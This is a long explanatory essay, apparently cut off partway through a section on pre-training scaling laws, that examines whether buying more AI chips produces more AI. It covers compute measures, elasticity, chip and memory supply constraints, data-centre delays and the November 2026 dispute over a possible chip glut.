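# Does buying more AI chips produce more AI?

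## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other AI in use today. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another example. The five biggest cloud companies plan to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Answer to the ‘A.I. Bubble’ Talk* (2026), and AI chips are a large part of what they are buying. Many people who sell, buy or regulate these chips believe that the number bought determines how much AI the world gets. This claim rests on a wider view that computing power limits progress in AI more than ideas, data or skilled people do. If that view is right, chip sales can be used to forecast AI, and a government that restricts chips also restricts AI. Whether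 it is right depends on what "more AI" means and on several steps between buying chips and having useful AI.

### What an AI chip does

A neural network consists of layers of simple nodes joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called its weight. To process a sentence or a picture, a computer multiplies the incoming numbers by the weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes much faster than an ordinary processor. GPUs are chips of this kind. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) explains that engineers first designed them for computer graphics. Graphics needs the same sort of parallel arithmetic.

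Each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and engineers rate a chip by how many it can do per second. People in the field use "compute" to mean the hardware, the hardware together with its software, or the quantity of calculation. The claim concerns the quantity, so compute is best taken as the amount of calculation available or used, in FLOP or FLOP per second.

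The chip stock is the total computing capacity of all AI chips in existence at a given date. It is measured by capacity rather than by number of chips because chips differ widely in how much calculation they can do. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, compares Nvidia's 2016 flagship chip with its 2022 flagship, the H100. The H100 cost six times as much and did seventeen times as much calculation per dollar, so one H100 does the work of about a hundred of the older chips. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

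Compute is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each, how long they run, and the fraction of top speed they reach in practice. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) calculates this for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that drew researchers to GPUs. AlexNet was trained on two gaming GPUs, each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, for about five and a half days. At an assumed third of top speed, that comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The largest training runs have now likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is about 200 million times as much as AlexNet used.

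### Three uses for the same chip

Training compute is the calculation used to produce one finished model. In the main stage, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights whenever its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A shorter stage, post-training, then adapts the model to particular tasks.

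Experimental compute is used for research runs that do not produce a released model. A team tries a new design at small scale, compares settings, and throws most of the results away. Vipra and Myers West cite estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, may have cost about $50 million in compute, and that the total was probably above $100 million once trial and error is included. On those estimates, the failed and preparatory runs cost at least as much as training the model itself.

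Inference compute is the calculation used to run a trained model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks a few characters long, and every token needs another pass through the model's weights. One answer takes very little compute, but hundreds of millions of answers can take more than training did.

Estimates differ on which use takes the most compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that most AI compute goes to inference, including web search, speech recognition and translation for billions of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. Both can be true, because the companies that build leading models are a small part of everyone who runs AI. Owners can also move chips from one use to another. OpenAI argued in 2018 that fleets bought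 for inference could later be used for training. A chip sale alone therefore does not determine what kind of AI the chips will produce. A developer with a fixed number of chips has to choose between making its next model better and serving more users with its current one.

### Two meanings of "more AI"

"More AI" can mean either more output from models of a given capability, for instance more tokens a day, or more capable models, which can do harder tasks. Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and with indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), that combine many benchmarks into one number.

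Suppose a firm runs a model on 1,000 chips to summarise contracts. The model writes a billion tokens a day and scores 60 per cent on a test of legal reasoning. If the firm buys another 1,000 chips and runs a second copy, output doubles to two billion tokens a day. The test score stays at about 60 per cent, because the copies have identical weights and mostly get the same questions wrong. If the firm instead keeps its original 1,000 chips and switches to a newer model that runs at the same speed and scores 80 per cent, capability rises while volume stays at a billion tokens a day.

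The two overlap a little, because the firm could also let both sets of chips work on the same contract. Reasoning systems, which are models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard problems when they have more compute per answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces results for one such model, s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions rose as researchers let it calculate for longer. If the firm used its chips this way, it would gain some capability but get through fewer contracts per chip.

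### Elasticity and binding inputs

Economists use elasticity to measure how much output changes with an input such as chips. It is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed.

Suppose a translation office delivers 100 pages a day, 50 from human translators and 50 from a model running on the office's own chips. People and chips can replace each other, and total output is the sum of the pages each produces. With 10 per cent more chips, the model produces 55 pages and the office delivers 105, a rise of 5 per cent, so the elasticity of output with respect to chips is 0.5. If half the translators resign, the office can make up the loss by buying 50 per cent more chips.

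Suppose the office now requires the model to draft every page and a person to check it before it goes out. The chips can draft 100 pages a day and the staff can check 100. Output is the smaller of the two numbers, so 10 per cent more chips yields 110 drafts but still only 100 finished pages, with ten drafts left unchecked each day. The elasticity is zero, and the checkers are the binding input, meaning the one whose shortage limits output, so that more of the others adds little. If the chips could draft only 80 pages a day, they would be the binding input and the elasticity would be one. It would stay at one until the office had 25 per cent more chips and then drop to zero, so an elasticity measured today can be a bad guide to the effect of a large expansion.

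Chip production has the same structure as the checking rule. A finished AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and supplied mostly by three companies, and extra amounts of other parts can't replace it. Epoch AI judges that this memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the case that buying chips produces AI needs five premises.

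1. Purchases become working compute. Manufacturers deliver the chips, and data centres power them and keep them busy.
2. More training compute gives more capability.
3. More inference compute gives more AI work.
4. Better algorithms also need compute, so research cannot take the place of chips.
5. No other input binds first.

The first premise depends partly on logistics, because chips need electricity, and Epoch AI warns that expensive chips will sit in warehouses if the grid cannot power them. The premise about training rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's error as a function of its size, its data and its training compute. Researchers broadly agree that error falls as these increase, but disagree about how much a given increase helps. The premise about inference looks the safest of the five, since twice as many machines can run twice as many copies of a model,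 though it doesn't cover whether anyone wants the extra output.

The premise about algorithms is less obvious, and the argument depends heavily on it. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so a new method that halves the compute needed doubles efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives growth of roughly two to six times a year for efficiency, and about five times a year for the training compute of the largest models. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency tripled each year, a middling value, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year. If efficiency could keep tripling without new chips, effective compute would still triple each year, and buying chips would matter much less than its advocates suppose.

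Some evidence suggests that the largest known gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers training at the frontier of compute saw efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while builders of small models saw progress much closer to the pace of hardware improvement. If so, a shortage of compute would slow both the discovery and the use of better methods. The estimates are for the pre-training of language models, and it is not yet known whether newer post-training methods behave the same way.

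Unlike the others, the last premise is about everything except chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, with skilled people needed for all three. Money and customers are also needed. Any of these could run short first, and which one does may change from year to year.

A reader can accept that buying more chips produces a larger volume of AI work without accepting that it produces more capable AI. The claim about volume requires only that purchases become working compute, that running more models yields more output, and that nothing else runs short. It would hold even if scaling laws failed. The claim about capability also depends on the premises about training and algorithms, which are the ones researchers dispute most.

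The claim also has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the volume of chips bought determines the volume of AI produced, so doubling the chip stock doubles AI output. This requires an elasticity that stays close to one as the stock grows. In the weak form, compute is one important input and often the scarcest. At a constant elasticity of 0.3, for example, ten times the chips would only about double the output, but chips could still fairly be called important. Much of the evidence offered for the strong form, such as a correlation between training compute and test scores, supports only the weak one.

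### Where the view came from

In May 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published the first widely cited numbers for this view. It estimated the compute used to train well-known systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. The compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, a 300,000-fold increase over the period. Moore's law, under which computing power doubled about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase. Better chips explained part of the rise, but OpenAI found that the main cause was researchers' use of more chips in parallel. The analysis is relevant to chip purchases because this growth depended on researchers' willingness to pay for more chips as well as on new ways to use them together.

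OpenAI's analysis did the most to popularise the link between chips and capability, but it was also more careful than its later reputation suggests. It named three drivers of AI (algorithms, data and compute), and OpenAI said it measured compute because compute is unusually easy to measure. An appendix listed recent results that had needed only modest amounts of compute. OpenAI chose compute per model as the number most likely to track the power of the best models. It warned that this number "differs greatly from total bulk compute", because there are limits to how many chips one training run can use, which is a reason not to infer capability from the total stock of chips.

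The trend was right about the general direction of growth but failed as an exact forecast. Carey (2018) replied within two months that experiments growing at such a rate would quickly become unaffordable. A later forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the largest training run had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, whereas a doubling every 3.4 months implied about ten. Growth then resumed at a lower rate. The fivefold annual increase in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is equivalent to a doubling about every five months, compared with OpenAI's tenfold annual increase.

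The best-known statement of the idea behind the numbers is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". Sutton draws his evidence from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search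 or learning at larger scale.

Sutton's argument is about which methods researchers should pursue as computation gets cheaper. He doesn't estimate how much AI an extra chip yields, and people still had to invent the methods he praises. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, reads the same history differently. In what she calls the hardware lottery, as Vipra and Myers West describe it, a research idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of its day. Neural networks languished for years until suitable machines existed. On this account, methods succeeded partly because they suited the available chips, so their success is weaker evidence of what other methods might have achieved.

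People who hold this view today include chipmakers, AI laboratories and policy institutes. IANS's *AI infra race reshapes nations* reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, told investors in February 2026 that "compute equals revenues". His statement is among the closest to the strong form of the claim, and he had more to gain from it than most. The laboratories express the view mostly by trying to buy more chips. Leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said that they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Congress in 2023 that his company was so short of GPUs that it would prefer fewer people to use its product. Such statements are good evidence that one more chip is worth its price to these companies, but they don't show how much the millionth extra chip would add.

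### Compute as a strategic resource

Policy institutes have made the fullest argument for the weak form. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to oil and steel, describing it as valuable, concentrated, controllable and scarce.

As evidence of compute's value, IAPS cites the correlation between training compute and benchmark scores, which has held for over a decade, and a press report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time made up 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had breakdowns. These shares suggest a large elasticity, because in the simplest textbook model an input's share of a firm's costs equals its elasticity. That would put compute's elasticity at somewhat over a half, higher than any other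 input's but well below one. The model fits AI companies poorly because they are racing for position, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

Concentration is the easiest property to establish. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 per cent, by the estimates IAPS uses. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can make. Governments can intervene in a supply chain this narrow, and since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. IAPS cites the Allied advantage in oil during the Second World War and notes that chip production is more concentrated than oil production ever was. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025,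 with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute.

As evidence of scarcity, IAPS points out that a flagship Nvidia GPU costs three times what it did five years earlier, after inflation. This is weak evidence, because each new chip also does far more, so the price of a unit of computation has fallen. Rental prices are stronger evidence. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2026 that customers renewing leases on the company's ageing Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, even though old computing equipment normally loses value.

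IAPS also argues that greater efficiency does not make chips matter less. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, but IAPS says developers who find a more efficient method use it to train larger models and serve more people, so they still want every chip they can get. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argues that scarcity itself fosters innovation. IAPS answers that if less compute were an advantage, countries would tax chip imports, companies would sell off their chips, and poorly equipped universities would be producing the leading algorithms. This rebuts the idea that having fewer chips is better, but having many more chips might still help only a little.

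Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), states the position most bluntly, calling compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability". She lists what limits compute, including factory capacity, memory, power generation and grid connections, and warns that a country without reliable power will lose its lead however many chips it has. The claim tends to merge two ideas, that compute limits AI and that chips limit compute. Her list suggests that the first may well be true in a place where the second is not.

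### The main sceptical positions

Few sceptics deny that AI needs compute. Most attack one of the premises.

Some doubt that more training compute improves AI much. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the famous graphs of steady improvement have logarithmic axes, which hide steeply diminishing returns. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, since small recent models such as Llama-3 8B outperform far larger ones such as Falcon 180B.

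Others, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, think ideas have become the scarce input. He says AI is returning to an "age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in CTech). *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

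Nvidia invests in companies that then buy its chips. Critics cited by Observer say this "circular financing" makes demand look larger than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the related possibility that companies will cut their spending sharply if the investment fails to bring in revenue.

Vipra and Myers West make a political argument. They accept that compute is scarce and that larger AI systems currently tend to be more capable. But they attribute the scarcity partly to public policy, and note that the cloud companies that own the hardware have strong incentives to keep AI systems large.

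## Does an order for chips add working compute?

An order adds to the world's working compute only if it leads to extra chips being made and those chips are powered, connected and used. Neither condition is safe to assume in late 2026. Several suppliers say they have already sold most of what they can make in 2027, so a large new order mostly changes who gets the chips. Over a longer period, the same order can help pay for new factories, which increases the total number of chips made.

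### From wafer to working machine

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and AMD send their chip designs to TSMC, which prints the circuits on wafers (thin discs of silicon) in factories called fabs. TSMC's most advanced fabs were already running at full capacity in spring 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, and a new one takes two to three years to build. Customers therefore reserve capacity far in advance. Amazon said in April that buyers had already reserved a significant part of the capacity of Trainium4, an AI chip due in 2027.

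High-bandwidth memory comes from separate factories. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three big producers, said in the spring that they had sold most of their 2026 supply. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that by November Micron had committed more than 75 per cent of its fiscal 2027 shipments, and that its managers could not say when supply would catch up with demand. TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a single package and cannot start until it has both, so a memory shortage leaves finished processors waiting.

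Server makers mount the packages in racks with ordinary processors (CPUs), cooling and networking gear. CPUs used to be a minor item, but AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, rely on them heavily. Morgan Stanley estimates that agents need one CPU for every GPU, while chatbots needed one for every twelve. CPUs and the optical parts that carry data between machines are now scarce too. Jim Anderson, head of the optical-parts maker Coherent, said that 2027 was "basically booked out" and that customers were reserving 2028. A new customer in November 2026 would wait more than a year.

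The racks then need a building and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 of its B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025. Each draws up to 1,400 watts, so together they need up to about 760 megawatts, not counting cooling. Local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025, according to one count cited by Hindustan Times. Even well-funded buyers have to wait. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed a $100 billion partnership with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity, with nearly a fifth due by the end of the year and the rest later.

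The main bottleneck seems to have shifted from chips to data centres during 2026. In the spring Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said there were not enough chips to fill the data centres then under construction. In November Chen (2026), in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging*, described construction delays and bottlenecks in power and permits, alongside surging chip demand. Both shortages can exist at once in different places. But where ready sites are scarcer than chips, an extra chip adds no working compute until a building is ready for it.

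### What a new order does when output is nearly fixed

The supply elasticity of chips is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by one per cent. Fabs and memory plants are already running at full capacity, so this elasticity is close to zero over a few months.

Suppose chipmakers sell a million AI chips a quarter at $30,000 each, and a new buyer wants 100,000 chips whatever they cost. For each 1 per cent rise in price, existing buyers cut their purchases by 1 per cent, or 10,000 chips, and chipmakers raise output by 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 chips (a supply elasticity of 0.1). The price therefore has to rise by about 9 per cent, to roughly $32,700, to make 100,000 chips available to the new buyer. The new buyer receives its full order, but chipmakers produce only about 9,000 more chips than they would have without it.

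In general, the share of an order met by new supply is *s* / (*s* + *d*), where *s* is the supply elasticity and *d* is the percentage by which other buyers cut back when the price rises by one per cent. The figures below are for the same order, with *d* held at 1.

| Supply elasticity | New price | Extra chips made | Chips taken from other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a few months) | $32,700 | 9,000 | 91,000 |
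| 1 (in between) | $31,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 (several years) | $30,750 | 75,000 | 25,000 |

These elasticities are assumptions chosen to show the range. The result also depends on how much other buyers cut back when the price rises. If they cut back by only 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, the short-run price has to rise by a third, and a third of the order comes from additional production. In practice, chipmakers also ration chips through queues and long-term contracts, so some of the effect is later delivery instead of a higher price.

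The effect of displacement on AI depends on who loses the chips. If another AI company loses them, the world's AI compute hardly changes, even though the buyer's grows. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of it rose by about a third that year. For a company like that, buying chips reliably produces compute, but part of the gain comes from taking a larger share of a fixed supply.

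In March 2026 OpenAI shut Sora, its video-generation tool, to free computing power for other products, and Anthropic began limiting customers' use at busy times. Both companies were spending heavily on capacity, but they could not get new chips soon enough and had to move existing ones between uses.

AI compute does rise if the buyer who loses out makes phones or laptops. Memory makers can switch some of their capacity from ordinary memory to the kind that AI chips need. The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* reports that AI companies have secured first access to memory through long-term deals, and that consumers are paying more for phones and computers as a result. Sam Altman defended this allocation, saying that memory in a home computer is in use perhaps 5 per cent of the time and would do more in a shared data centre. His figure was a remark on a podcast, not a measurement,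 but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since many users can keep one machine busy. Shifting capacity in this way allows the supply of AI chips to grow more than the supply of chips in general. The shift is limited, because the more of the world's memory and wafers AI already takes, the less remains to take from others.

### Do more orders build more factories?

Shortages may still correct themselves, because high prices make new fabs profitable and a customer who signs a long contract removes much of the builder's risk. Coherent has such a contract, worth about $20 billion, with one major AI company. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*, and expects to incur about half by the end of 2030.

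The investment figures only partly support the reply. Hindustan Times compared the spending plans of the five biggest cloud companies with those of about 50 makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment. Since 2024 the cloud companies had tripled their annual investment, while the hardware makers had raised theirs by half. In 2026 the hardware makers would invest less than a third as much as their customers. TSMC planned to spend about $55 billion, up 34 per cent in a year, but its sales had grown faster, so its investment fell from around half of sales in 2022 to a third.

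Customers' spending rose by roughly 200 per cent, while suppliers' investment rose by roughly 50 per cent. The ratio is not a supply elasticity, which would compare changes in output and price, but it does suggest that suppliers are responding much less than one for one. One reason is that a fab takes years to build and many more to pay off, whereas a change in software can alter demand within months. If the fab stands idle, the company that built it bears the loss. Elon Musk's response is to build his own, a "Terafab" that he says would produce more processing power a year than today's entire industry. It is unlikely to start before 2028, and then at a fraction of that scale.

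But output has grown much faster than one would expect from these investment figures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 152,000 AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about 690,000 in the first quarter of 2024. Nobody can build a fab in a year, so most of the extra chips must have come from plants that were already built or nearly finished. This is the best evidence that chip supply can respond quickly to a jump in demand, such as the one that followed ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that supply could do so again, because AI chips were a smaller share of those plants' output in 2023, and the most advanced fabs now have no spare capacity.

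Better designs explain much of the growth since. Each new generation of chips does more calculation for a similar amount of factory capacity. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has risen about 1.6 times a year since 2015. If the total computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5 times a year, the number of chips needs to grow only about 1.6 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65 per cent. Sales revenue pays for design work as well as factories, so sustained demand also contributes to better designs, although a single extra order placed today does not.

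### How fast the chip stock has grown

The most widely used measure of the world's total AI computing capacity comes from Epoch AI. It estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI works out how many chips each designer sold from financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, then converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's top speed with that of Nvidia's H100. An A100 from 2020 counts as about 0.3 H100s and a B300 from 2025 as about 2.5. To get the growth rate, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the quarterly totals and takes the slope. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the chips sold so far were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s.

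The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 4.1 times a year. It reflects how closely the quarterly points follow the line and leaves out errors in the points themselves, some of which could be large. Epoch AI labels several of its figures for Amazon's chips as speculative and warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei too literally. The data for Nvidia start in 2022, but those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start in 2024. Epoch AI thinks this gap matters little, because the makers missing from the early data accounted for less than a tenth of production at the start of 2024.

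More seriously, the 3.3 figure averages over an exceptional year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, before growth slowed to 2.5 times a year. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies capacity by about 36, compared with about 16 at the slower rate. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not entered the company's sales figures by July 2026.

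Neither growth rate shows the effect of one more order, because orders grew over the same years that factories and designs improved, and all three affect the total. But growth was fastest just after demand jumped, then slowed while customers kept increasing their spending, which suggests that the industry used up its spare capacity first.

### Rental prices for older chips

Companies that don't want to own chips rent them by the hour, and these rents respond to a shortage faster than factory prices do. Hindustan Times reported that the rent for an H100, launched in 2022, rose by around 30 per cent between November 2025 and spring 2026 because customers who could not get newer chips settled for older ones. The rise is unusual because newer chips provide more computing power for the money. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, a B300 costs about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $25,000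 for an H100. Buyers who could get either would choose the B300, and the rent for an H100 would fall.

Colette Kress's figure for renewed leases on Hopper chips, the H100's generation, was much bigger, at up to twice the original rate. The 30 per cent is the change in the going rent over about half a year, whereas Kress compared new contracts with old ones at a later date and gave the largest increase. Suppose one customer originally signed at $1.50 an hour and another at $2.50, and both renew at $3. The first now pays double and the second pays 20 per cent more, though the market rent is the same for both. Kress also had an interest in choosing a striking example, since a chip that holds its value is easier to sell.

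High rents add a little supply, because owners keep running old machines they would have retired and have more reason to rent out idle ones. Beyond that, a higher rent moves the same chips to whoever will pay most.

### Chips owned and compute used

Epoch AI counts chips when designers sell them, which may be months before anyone switches them on, and treats the difference as marginal. But if the total computing power sold grows 2.5 times a year and every chip takes three months to install, about a fifth of that total is not yet installed at any moment. With a six-month delay, the share is more than a third. A constant delay doesn't change the growth rate. If the delay lengthened from three months to six over one year, though, working capacity would only double that year, while sales figures showed growth of 2.5 times. The data-centre delays of late 2026 could therefore widen the gap between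 chips sold and working compute, and the sales data would not show it.

Builders of the largest sites have kept pace so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. These projects have the most money and attention, so they may not be typical of other sites.

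Installed chips don't work all the time. Some fail, and because a large training run keeps thousands of chips in step, one failure can halt the others until engineers restart from a saved copy. Some sit idle between jobs or outside busy hours. Even a busy chip rarely reaches its top speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Suppose a company owns 100 chips, has installed 80, and finds 95 per cent of those in working order. If the working chips are busy 70 per cent of the time, at 40 per cent of top speed, the company gets as much computation as about 21 chips running constantly at top speed.

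Companies rarely publish such figures for their whole fleets, so many compute estimates rely on assumed ones. OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet, for example, assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. If a company always gets the same fraction of the compute it owns, doubling its chips still doubles its working compute, even if that fraction is as low as 21 per cent. The gain is smaller if the fraction falls as the fleet grows, for instance because more chips have to wait for one another. A company can also get more compute by raising the fraction instead of buying chips. In the example, raising the speed of busy chips from 40 to 50 per cent of the maximum adds as much compute as buying a quarter more chips.

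Top speed can also understate how much useful capacity recently sold chips have added. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the top speed of the world's chips grew 2.6 times. The capacity estimate uses a separate index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, because running a model depends on all three.

Chips also usually become obsolete before they break. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model that developers trained on it. After that, owners move the chips to lighter work or retire them. For now this hardly affects the total, because capacity is growing 2.5 times a year, so chips more than four years old make up less than 3 per cent of all capacity ever sold. If sales levelled off, a large part of each year's purchases would replace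 old machines, and buying the same number of chips every year would eventually add nothing to the stock.

### The November 2026 dispute over a glut

On 16 November 2026 Altman told a conference in San Francisco that chipmakers were overestimating how much OpenAI would buy. He said many of them were talking to the same suppliers, "assuming that we’re going to buy all of their chips." He expected demand for computing to keep growing in the long run but doubted that supply would match it in the meantime. 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), a Chinese account of his remarks, gives his explanation. For years there was essentially one supplier of AI chips, so anyone planning wafer capacity could ask companies like OpenAI about their expected needs and get a usable answer. Now that there are several suppliers, each can count the same demand as its own.

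Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said demand exceeded supply, and AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80 per cent in 2027. Micron's and Coherent's order books are mostly full. Nvidia's revenue rose from $96.2 billion to $107.6 billion in a single quarter, according to Fakti.bg.

Both accounts can be true. Suppose an AI laboratory has room for a million chips and is in talks with three designers. Each designer expects to sell it 600,000 chips and reserves enough memory and optical parts to make them. The parts makers then have orders to supply 1.8 million chips and truthfully report that they are sold out, even though the laboratory has no room for 800,000 of those chips. A full order book is therefore weak evidence against Altman unless the orders bind the buyers. Micron describes its shipments as committed. A commitment is stronger than a reservation, but how much stronger depends on what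 a customer would lose by cancelling.

Altman is not neutral, because a buyer gains when sellers believe they are competing for limited orders. He has also urged TSMC to build more capacity, and days before the conference he asked Samsung's executives to invest more while warning them that memory demand could swing in the short term (박 and 임, 2026, *'AI 단기 거품론' 시인한 올트먼… "장기적으론 수요 폭발*). A customer would like suppliers to build plenty and carry the risk themselves. The warning was not new, though. A year earlier, La Razón's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI y creador de ChatGPT* quoted him as certain that a glut would come at some point, perhaps in two or three years and perhaps in five or six.

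In November SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of world spending on AI chips by 28 per cent for 2028, 41 per cent for 2029 and 40 per cent for 2030. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, questioned whether demand had really collapsed, since only ten days earlier SemiAnalysis had identified more than nine gigawatts of data-centre capacity behind SpaceX's expansion plans. He regards plans for 2027 and most of 2028 as largely settled. SemiAnalysis still expects spending to more than double between 2026 and 2030, to $923 billion. It lowered its estimate of the total area of silicon in AI chips shipped over those years by only 17 per cent, and by Newman's reading it cut the expected price of one future Nvidia chip by 38 per cent. The periods don't match exactly, but much of the cut in forecast spending seems to come from lower prices, and a smaller part from fewer chips.

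Share prices are little help in judging whether chip orders add working compute. Nvidia's fell by almost 29 per cent in the month to mid-November, but its long-time chief executive, Jensen Huang, left during that month, and investors were reacting to his departure as well.

Chip orders may fall through for lack of financing before they do for lack of demand. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that by the third quarter, five of the largest cloud companies would be investing more cash than their operations bring in. Smaller firms that buy chips and rent them out are more exposed to a loss of financing. CoreWeave lost $709 million in a quarter and paid $846 million in interest, and the net debt of its rival IREN rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay another such firm, Nscale, up to $44.6 billion, but the fees start only as Anthropic accepts delivery,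 so Nscale must finance the machines first. If lenders pull back, buyers could cancel orders that looked firm even though the final customers still want the compute.

During a glut, how much working compute a new order added would depend on what had caused the glut. If buyers had run short of money or customers, chips would be cheap and powered buildings would be available to house them, so an order would add working compute almost one for one. If the cause was late data centres, the new chips would go into storage with the surplus.

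## How much capability extra training compute buys

A developer with working chips can use them for a larger training run. Experiments published since 2020 let developers predict fairly well how much a larger run will lower a model's prediction error. The experiments are a much poorer guide to what the model will be able to do, which is what most buyers of chips care about.

### The scaling law for pre-training

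During pre-training, a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

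L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of weights in the model, which researchers usually call parameters.
- D is the number of tokens of training text.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word.
- A/N^α is the extra error due to the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra error due to the limited amount of text.
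- A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs.

More compute can reduce only the size term and the data term, whose sum is the reducible error.

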